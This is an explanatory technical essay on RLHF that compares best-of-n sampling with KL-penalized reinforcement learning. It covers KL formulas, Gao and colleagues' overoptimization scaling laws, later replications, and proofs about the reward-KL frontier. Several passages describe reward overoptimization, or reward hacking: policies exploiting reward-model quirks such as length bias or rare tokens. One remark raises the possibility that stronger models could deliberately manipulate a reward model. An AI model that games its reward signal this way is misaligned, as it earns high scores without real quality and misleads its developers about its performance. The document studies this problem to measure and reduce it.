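# What best-of-n sampling shows about the value of KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback

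## Two ways to optimize a language model against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to what people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score new answers. Developers then steer the language model towards high-scoring answers, commonly in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates several answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score, with no change to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights so that a single answer from the new model tends to score well. With RL, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before optimization, typically after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. The standard measure of that movement is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

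In experiments, best-of-n gains more reward per unit of KL than reinforcement learning does. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted this in an appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This result raises the question of how useful an explicit KL penalty is.

Three possible conclusions need different evidence. The most direct is that RL with a KL penalty produces more KL divergence than its gain in reward requires. Establishing this requires knowing how much reward the exact solution to the penalized objective achieves at a given KL, since a disappointing result could also come from the training algorithm.

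Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance is "an inadequate metric for quantity of (over)optimization". Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while real quality falls. Whether KL is a poor gauge of that risk depends on how well it predicts the drop in quality, both within one optimization method and between methods.

Reward per unit of KL is little help in judging the boldest conclusion, that selecting outputs is a safer default than changing weights. Safety also depends on what else training changes in the model and on what people can inspect before an answer goes out. In an explainer for OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao make a much smaller claim for best-of-n, that it performs reliably and is easy to analyze mathematically.

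### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra output, a single number. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that they had already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, added such an output, and trained it on people's choices between two summaries of the same post. For each pair the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become probable. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

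A reward model predicts which of two texts a labeler would pick, for texts like those in its training data. This is only a rough measure of quality, partly because the judgments are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The model is also trained on a limited number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of texts, and it learns shortcuts. When people in the same project improved summaries by shortening them, other people preferred the improved version about three quarters of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher less than two thirds of the time, because it was biased towards length. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes cruder cases, such as a language model that repeats rare tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) because a quirk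 of the reward model gives them high scores.

Errors of this kind do little harm when the reward model only ranks ordinary text. They matter more under optimization, because a search for high scores finds text that the reward model overrates as well as text that is good. Lambert distinguishes this overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the intended goal.

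Researchers distinguish between a proxy reward, the learned score that they optimize, and a gold reward, which represents true quality and which they measure but do not optimize. Human judgments would be the natural gold reward, but collecting enough of them is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large, fixed reward model, which labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models and whose own score serves as the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Such experiments can show how a proxy departs from the gold model, but they cannot show the gold model's own errors.

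### KL divergence

KL divergence is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. ("Policy" is the RL word for whatever produces the outputs.) In symbols, with π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference model,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Suppose the reference model answers a question with A or B, each half the time, and the optimized model answers A 90% of the time. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for B. Weighting these by the optimized model's probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A model that always answers A has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum when the reference model gives two answers equal probability.

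The average is taken over the new policy's outputs, so KL is large when the new policy often produces text that the reference model almost never produces. It is infinite if the new policy can produce text that the reference model cannot. For a real language model, y is a whole answer, and its log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n independent answers to the prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. No weights change, but the output probabilities differ from those of a single draw, so best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the reference model like any other policy.

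That divergence has a simple formula. Give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. For a single draw, all values of u are equally likely. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the best draw has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of answers at that rank. Averaging its logarithm over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

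KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is up to one nat less than log n. Always drawing from the top 1/n of answers would give a divergence of log n, but the highest-scoring of n samples sometimes falls below the top 1/n.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | True KL with two equally likely answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
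| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

The middle column grows slowly. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Many papers used the formula in the right-hand column as if it always held. It is exact when rewards are continuous and two draws never tie. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their example is the two-answer model, with one answer better than the other. Best-of-n misses the better answer only if all n draws miss it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

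The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is usually close to exact for long free-form answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that its error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely answer. If n = 64 and no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.01 nats. The formula can greatly overstate the divergence when answers are one word long or when the model nearly always gives the same reply to a prompt. The overstatement makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is, so it cannot explain the advantage that experiments report for best-of-n.

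### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

RL training repeats a loop. The current model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights raises the probability of answers that did better than expected. With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence counts against reward. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] from the score of every sampled summary, and the average of that deduction is the penalty term. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes.

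One can write down the policy that maximizes J exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the short derivation: set the derivative of J with respect to each answer's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The log-probability of an answer then equals its log-probability under the reference model plus r(y)/β plus a constant. Hence

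π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the penalized optimum. It keeps the reference model's distribution and reweights it, so that an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by exp(1/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

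In the two-answer model, the two methods can match exactly. Let the better answer have reward 1 and the worse one reward 0. Best-of-4 returns the better answer with probability 15/16, and so does the penalized optimum when β is about 0.37. With more than two possible answers, the methods generally give different distributions, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores while the penalized optimum uses their size. For example, raising the top answer's reward from 1 to 10 would not change how often best-of-n returns it, but the penalized optimum at the same β would put nearly all its probability on that answer.

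The formula describes the best possible distribution, but a training run adjusts a finite set of weights using a sample of answers and may stop far from that optimum. Much of the dispute over wasted divergence depends on this difference between the optimal distribution and the trained model.

RLHF experiments often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has its own way of limiting how far each update moves the policy. This limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes two forms of it. The usual form, clipping, takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy just before the update, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. The other form is a penalty on the KL divergence from the policy before the update. Its coefficient doubles when an update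 moves the policy much too far and halves when an update moves it much too little. Clipping worked better in the paper's experiments.

Either way, the point of comparison moves with the policy. If the band allows a rise of 20% per update, a token that starts with a probability of 10% can reach 12% after one update and 62% after ten, with every step inside the limit. A penalty on KL from the reference model would apply to the whole change. However, Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit makes the divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly. They set the explicit KL penalty to zero in most of their RL experiments, but PPO's limit still restrained the policy in those runs.

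### What the penalty is meant to do

Researchers most often say that the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. The reward model learned from texts that resemble the reference model's output, and its scores are least trustworthy on other text. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model had seen. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that the policy can drift into text that the reward model rates highly but that is low in quality or gibberish. Some researchers set a fixed limit on KL for the same reason, instead of using a penalty. Aouad and colleagues call such a divergence budget the consensus recipe against overoptimization.

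The KL penalty is also meant to preserve fluency and diversity, which would matter even with a flawless reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that a policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on a handful if several tie. People would seldom want a model that could write only one answer, even the best one. The penalized optimum avoids this collapse because it keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give. Average gold reward alone can fail to show this benefit, because a model that repeats one excellent answer would score very well.

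A third aim of the penalty is to stabilize training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions preventing unstable behaviour as well as preventing overfitting to the reward model. PPO's own limit also exists to keep training stable, so the penalty's separate contribution is hard to guess without an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed.

These purposes matter more in some settings than in others, and some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, replaces the reward model with a rule that gives an answer 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 if it does not. This removes the risk that a learned score will become unreliable far from the reference model. But the paper gives a different reason for removing the KL term. Training for long reasoning moves a model far from where it began, so the developers judged the restriction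 unnecessary.

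## The experiment that compared reward gained per unit of KL

The usual source for the claim that best-of-n gains more reward per unit of KL is an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They optimized the same language model against the same reward models by both methods, and recorded how the gold reward changed as the policy moved away from the reference model. Their main RL runs had no explicit KL penalty, so the gap they found separates best-of-n from unpenalized RL. (In a few extra runs with a penalty, the gold reward at a given KL stayed the same.)

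### How the experiment worked

All the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In the main runs, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on human-written answers from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and used the result as the reference model. The prompts were instructions for a broad range of language tasks.

The researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. It scored pairs of answers from the policy, and the answer with the higher score always counted as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Unlike human judgments, these labels were perfectly consistent, so the proxies' errors came from limited size and data rather than from noisy labels. The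 researchers then shifted every reward model so that the reference model's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference model's average.

Best-of-n ran up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Drawing new samples for each n would have been wasteful, so Gao and colleagues reused a large pool of answers to each prompt and calculated the average outcome over all subsets of size n. With a pool of four answers and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked answer wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. Weighting the answers' gold scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives the expected gold reward of best-of-2.

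### The two fitted curves

KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so a shift in probabilities that is twice as large gives about four times the KL. Gao and colleagues therefore plotted rewards against d, the square root of KL. They fitted a different curve to each method:

gold reward under best-of-n = d(α − β·d)

gold reward under RL = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and between reward models. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial slope, while in the RL curve it is the gain at d = 1, where log d is zero. In both curves, a larger β means the gain erodes sooner.

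The researchers found these formulas by trying different curves on their data. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it predicted the new results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The RL formula has a known flaw: its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version predicted rewards at larger distances substantially less well.

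The square root also has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that no policy whose KL is at most K can gain more than σ√(2K). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) likewise describes the square-root relationship as an information-theoretic upper bound. Such a bound applies to any policy, whether produced by selection or training, so it cannot explain why the two methods differ.

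Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score rather than the distance at which it occurs.) For RL, the slope is α − β·log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β·exp(α/β − 1).

The table below illustrates the shapes with invented coefficients, not Gao and colleagues' estimates. It uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for RL.

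| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 4 | out of reach | 0.97 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.11 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.05 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats of KL, which takes about 1,400 samples. RL needs about 15 nats to match what best-of-n achieves at 4 nats, but it eventually reaches a higher peak. Best-of-n is impractical at such large KL values, because reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

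The RL curve is also flatter beyond its peak, whatever the coefficients. At twice the peak distance, which is four times the peak KL, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of zero, while the RL formula still gives 61% of its maximum.

### What the two methods did

RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and far more before overoptimization set in. Each nat of KL therefore raised the gold reward less under RL, but also lowered it less once it had begun to fall.

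RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL. At first, RL needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

Best-of-n therefore gives more gold reward at a small KL budget, but RL gives more, at least in this setup, if developers can stop each method at its best point. Reward per unit of KL measures efficiency, so it doesn't show which method can reach the higher gold reward.

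Larger proxy reward models helped both best-of-n sampling and RL. Under RL, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy while β fell smoothly, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

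Gao and colleagues suggest that one cause makes the gold reward rise less than the proxy reward and another makes it fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any increase in the proxy reward is noise and the other half is gold reward, so this noise can reduce the gain but not reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on text unlike its training data, such as a learned preference for longer answers that persists at lengths where more text no longer helps.

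Selection can be erratic on a single question in ways that averages over many prompts don't show. The paper lists the best-of-n answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters chose for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it chose a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole, which had a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

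### Why KL grows faster in RL

Gao and colleagues begin their explanation with how each method moves away from the reference model. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In RL, each update builds on the one before. Without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so twice as much training gave about four times the KL.

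We would expect quadratic growth if successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction, because the distance d then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and KL is the square of d. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, so KL would grow only linearly.

These growth rates explain why RL can easily reach a large KL and best-of-n cannot. They do not fully explain why RL earns less reward at the same KL, because samples and training steps are different units, and RL could match best-of-n if the reward rose fast enough with each step. Part of the gap may come from policy changes that, as Gao and colleagues note, can raise KL without changing either reward.

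In OpenAI's explainer, Hilton and Gao call best-of-n the "brute force" approach, more efficient per nat than RL when the KL budget is small but computationally inefficient when it is large. In settings such as summarization, they had typically reached a KL of about 10 nats with RL before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same KL.

### Limits of the experiment

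The gold reward came from a model, which can be wrong. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models resemble one another. A proxy may share some of the gold model's mistakes, and those mistakes would count as real improvements in the experiment. The setup also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

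The experiment used only the InstructGPT environment, though the researchers report visually similar results from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web. They expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

The PPO settings are probably the most important limit on the claim about efficiency. Gao and colleagues mostly used defaults and say that other settings might produce different trends. Best-of-n has no training settings to tune, and the reference model, the reward model and n determine its result. The RL curve reflects one configuration of one algorithm, and better tuning could raise it, so the size of the gap between the two methods depends partly on how PPO was configured.

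### What later comparisons found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the two-method design with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. They reproduced the main trends for both methods, including gold rewards that rise and then fall. With best-of-n, however, they found overoptimization hard to see until they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. Limited computing kept them to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, which took roughly 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor.

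Coste and colleagues point out that their KL values for PPO and best-of-n are not on the same scale, so the fact that their PPO plots run to a KL of 150 doesn't by itself confirm that RL uses more KL. For best-of-n they used the standard formula, and for PPO they averaged half the square of the log ratio between the two policies' probabilities. That estimate works well when the policies are close together but can be badly off when they are far apart. For example, if every sampled answer had a log ratio of 10, the true KL would be 10 nats and the estimate would be 50. The study is therefore better evidence for the shape of the PPO curve than for any ratio between the two methods' KL.

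The final answers also had different flaws. When PPO optimized a single reward model, the trained model's answers became long and repetitive. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, it kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The best-of-n answer to the same question was short but added an irrelevant claim about a direct flight from San Francisco.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tested RL that did include a KL penalty. They took a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews and rewarded it for writing positive ones, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Best-of-n again gave the best combination of high reward and low KL. The researchers also used PPO to train a model to imitate the output distribution of best-of-n. Among the methods that change weights, this one came closest to best-of-n. It produced half of the results that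 no other trained model beat on both reward and KL. Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty produced 4% of them in one comparison and 33% in the other.

PPO trained both of these models, so at least part of ordinary PPO's disadvantage came from the objective or its settings rather than from changing weights in itself. Amini and colleagues ran ordinary PPO with a software library's default settings, a weakness their study shares with the original. Their sentiment test also had no separate gold reward, so it can show how efficiently each method raises the score being optimized, but not how much each method overoptimizes.

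Other researchers have treated the gap as a general pattern. Lambert writes that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) write that best-of-n often gives the better trade-off between reward and KL, and they cite Gao and colleagues' curves as part of their evidence.

The shapes of the two curves are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. A logarithmic term therefore does not reliably show that the policy's weights were changed.

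Using the same reward model for both methods may not make the comparison fair. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. In RL, however, the same reward model can do worse than a less accurate one. The measured gap between the two methods could therefore change with the reward model, even with the same algorithms.

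Tests on newer models have confirmed the best-of-n part of these findings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three kinds of reward model on two small Gemma models from Google, with n up to 405 and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. The answers chosen by the conventional reward model had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores.

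The closest recent counterpart to the full comparison is Aouad and colleagues' 2026 study, which applied best-of-n and an idealized form of RL to the same answers. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Best-of-n selected from this pool, while the idealized RL reweighted it using the formula for the penalized optimum. They then measured how the peak gold reward grew as the number of comparisons used to train the proxy rose from 600 to 300,000. The same type of curve fit both methods almost equally well, and the share of variation it explained differed between them by at most one percentage point.

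That result suggests that the two methods benefit similarly from better reward models when RL reaches its exact solution. It does not establish that they reached equally high peaks or gained the same reward per nat. The idealized RL could also only produce answers from the pool, which capped its KL at log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies to future work, so the direct evidence that such policies use more KL still comes from much older and smaller models.

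## Whether the gap shows that the penalized objective wastes divergence

A trained policy can earn less reward per nat than best-of-n either because the distribution that maximizes its objective is inefficient or because training never reaches that distribution. Only the first would be a fault of the KL penalty itself, and a short proof rules it out, at least for the proxy reward.

### Why no policy beats the penalized optimum at the same KL

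The penalized optimum gives each answer the probability π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z. If we put that expression into J, the average reward minus the penalty, we find that for any policy π

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* has the highest J of any policy. Now take another policy with the same KL from the reference model as π*. Both pay the same penalty, so the difference in J is simply a difference in average reward:

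reward under π* − reward under π = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so best-of-n can at most match the penalized optimum's reward at a given KL. As β falls from a large value towards zero, π* moves from the reference model towards the highest-scoring answer and traces out the reward-KL frontier, the highest reward attainable at each KL. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) note that the optimum must by definition do at least as well as every other method, and set out to explain why best-of-n still often beats more elaborate methods in practice.

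If a policy trained with a KL penalty earns less proxy reward than best-of-n at the same KL, it has not reached the optimum of its own objective. Optimizing that objective better would close the gap.

The proof covers only proxy reward, but Gao and colleagues measured the gap in gold reward. Two policies with the same KL and the same proxy reward can differ in gold reward, so the penalized optimum could still have the lower gold reward. Their main RL runs also had no KL penalty, so they weren't optimizing the penalized objective, and nothing in the objective they did use rewarded a lower KL.

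*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n is itself the optimum of a KL-penalized objective, with a different reward. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n · exp((n−1) · log u). Comparing this with exp(r/β) shows that the reward is log u and β is 1/(n−1). Best-of-4 thus exactly solves a KL-penalized problem with β = 1/3, and best-of-1,000 solves one with β = 1/999. The efficiency of best-of-n could therefore at most favour one choice of reward over another, which is another reason to think the penalized form does not itself waste divergence.

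When log rank is the reward, most of the incentive is to avoid bad answers. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 points, while moving it from the median to the very top adds only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this asymmetry and rank's insensitivity to the scale of the scores together make log rank harder to exploit than the raw score.

### How close best-of-n comes to the frontier

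The answer depends on which reward we average. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses the win rate, the probability that an answer from the new policy scores at least as high as a fresh answer from the reference model. For an answer at rank u that probability is u, so the win rate is the average rank. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1) when ties are negligible. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where the constant c sets the KL.

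Gui and colleagues found that the two win rates never differ by as much as one percentage point. The gap is widest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows. They prefer win rates to average scores because a choice between two answers reveals which is better and not by how much. (The logistic loss used to train reward models does produce a scale, but only by assuming that people's choices follow the logistic formula.)

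Best-of-n does less well on average scores. Suppose the scores of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The penalized optimum then shifts the whole distribution up by 1/β at a KL of 1/(2β²), so its gain is √(2·KL). The gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The table covers both measures and uses the optimum for each.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, optimum | Score gain, best-of-n | Score gain, optimum |
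|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n obtains 91% to 94% of the possible gain in score. The penalized optimum could reach the score of best-of-4 with 0.53 nats of divergence instead of 0.64, so in this example best-of-n, not the penalized objective, wastes a little divergence.

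Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a square-root ceiling holds even when the reference model's rewards are not exactly normal, as long as they have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

Best-of-n and the optimum have nearly equal average rewards, but they are different distributions. By the identity above, the distance from best-of-n to the optimum is the shortfall in reward divided by β. With normally distributed scores, it is 0.11 nats for n = 4 and 0.67 nats for n = 1,000. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a policy lies within ε/β nats of the optimum if it stays within a KL budget and comes within ε of the best possible reward.

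They use this result to show that, under strong assumptions, the two methods converge for very long answers. They assume that every token is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the reward of an answer is the sum of the rewards of its tokens. If the KL budget grows in proportion to the answer's length, and the number of samples grows as the exponential of that budget, best-of-n and the optimum end up with matching expected rewards. In one of their examples, with a vocabulary of three tokens and answers of ten tokens, the average token frequencies under best-of-n nearly match those of the optimum even at n ≈ 3.

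Language models choose each token based on earlier ones. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) therefore extend the result to models in which the next token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring positions. They prove that the KL divergence between the two methods' distributions, divided by the answer's length, goes to zero.

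These theorems make the efficiency of best-of-n less surprising, but they are weak guidance for the values of n that people use. The difference per token can vanish while the total over the answer stays large. The required number of samples is also impractically large for long answers, because a divergence of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens comes to 20 nats, or about 485 million samples. And there is no reason to expect a reward model's score for a whole answer to be a sum over neighbouring tokens.

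Balasundaram and Rameshwar also worked out exactly when the two methods agree on a single draw, assuming that scores are continuous. The scores must have an upper limit, and the amount by which answers fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution, so answers are most common near the limit and become rarer further below it. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-n equals the penalized optimum with β = s/(n−1) for any n. The table still shows a gap because normal scores have no upper limit.

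### Where best-of-n falls clearly short

Best-of-n can do much worse when there are few possible answers and their scores are unevenly spaced, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers. The reference model produces them with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Plain best-of-n stays well below the frontier until n is about 50, when it returns the best answer 92% of the time.

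Best-of-4 returns the middle answer half the time and the best one 19% of the time, for an average reward of 0.24 at a true KL of 0.42 nats. The penalized optimum with the same KL returns the middle answer 19% of the time and the best one 34% of the time, for an average reward of 0.32. Since the reference model averages 0.09, best-of-4 achieves only about two thirds of the gain possible at that KL. Much of its divergence comes from making the middle answer more likely, which ranks second but is hardly better than the worst.

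That paper's remedy, soft best-of-n, still leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ has the same role as β. As n grows, its distribution approaches the penalized optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 100 samples and λ = 0.5, this bound is 0.014 nats, which is negligible. With λ = 0.1, it is 55 nats, which is too loose to be useful, so strong optimization may need many more samples. Developers can therefore pursue the penalized objective without RL, so whether the objective is a good one is a separate question from whether to use selection or training.

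Best-of-n has another weakness when there is more than one prompt. As long as ties in reward are rare, its KL is the same on every prompt, regardless of how much reward there is to gain. The penalized optimum uses one β for all prompts, so its KL is larger where rewards vary more.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts with normally distributed scores, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. For a standard deviation of σ, the penalized optimum raises the mean score by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). Setting the average KL equal to best-of-4's 0.636 nats gives β ≈ 1.98.

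| Prompt | KL, best-of-4 | Gain, best-of-4 | KL, penalized optimum | Gain, penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation 3 | 0.64 | 3.09 | 1.15 | 4.54 |
| Average | 0.64 | 2.06 | 0.64 | 2.52 |

The optimum gains over a fifth more than best-of-n with a fixed n, for the same average KL. An optimum restricted to 0.636 nats on each prompt would gain 2.26 on average, so more than half of the advantage comes from dividing KL unequally between the prompts. Best-of-n could recover some of the difference by varying n. Best-of-2 on the first prompt and best-of-7 on the second would gain 2.31 on average at almost the same KL.

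The near-optimality results above do not account for this. Yang and colleagues set a separate KL budget for each prompt. Gui and colleagues average over prompts, but ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so moving KL between prompts gains nothing. Experiments that plot average reward against average KL allow such transfers. If score spreads differ between prompts, the frontier in those plots is further above the best-of-n curve than single-prompt calculations suggest, and a trained policy below that curve is further from its optimum than the visible gap. It is less clear whether the extra reward is worth having, since a wide spread of scores may reflect the reward model's errors as well as real differences in quality.

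### What could hold trained policies below the frontier

Some of the gap may come from drift unrelated to reward. The KL divergence from the reference model is exactly the sum of two parts, the shift in the distribution of scores and the average shift in the choice among equally scored answers. The second part is zero for best-of-n and for the penalized optimum, because both multiply an answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its score. RL training can make the second part positive, because an update that favours one good answer also changes the probability of other text that shares its wording or style.

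Such drift can add a lot of KL. A reference model might open half its answers with one stock phrase and half with another, and the reward model might score both alike. A trained policy that always uses one of the phrases adds 0.69 nats, which is more than the whole KL of best-of-4. Ten independent habits of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than the KL of best-of-1,000. Gao and colleagues mention changes that raise KL without affecting reward, but we can't tell from that remark how much of the gap they explain.

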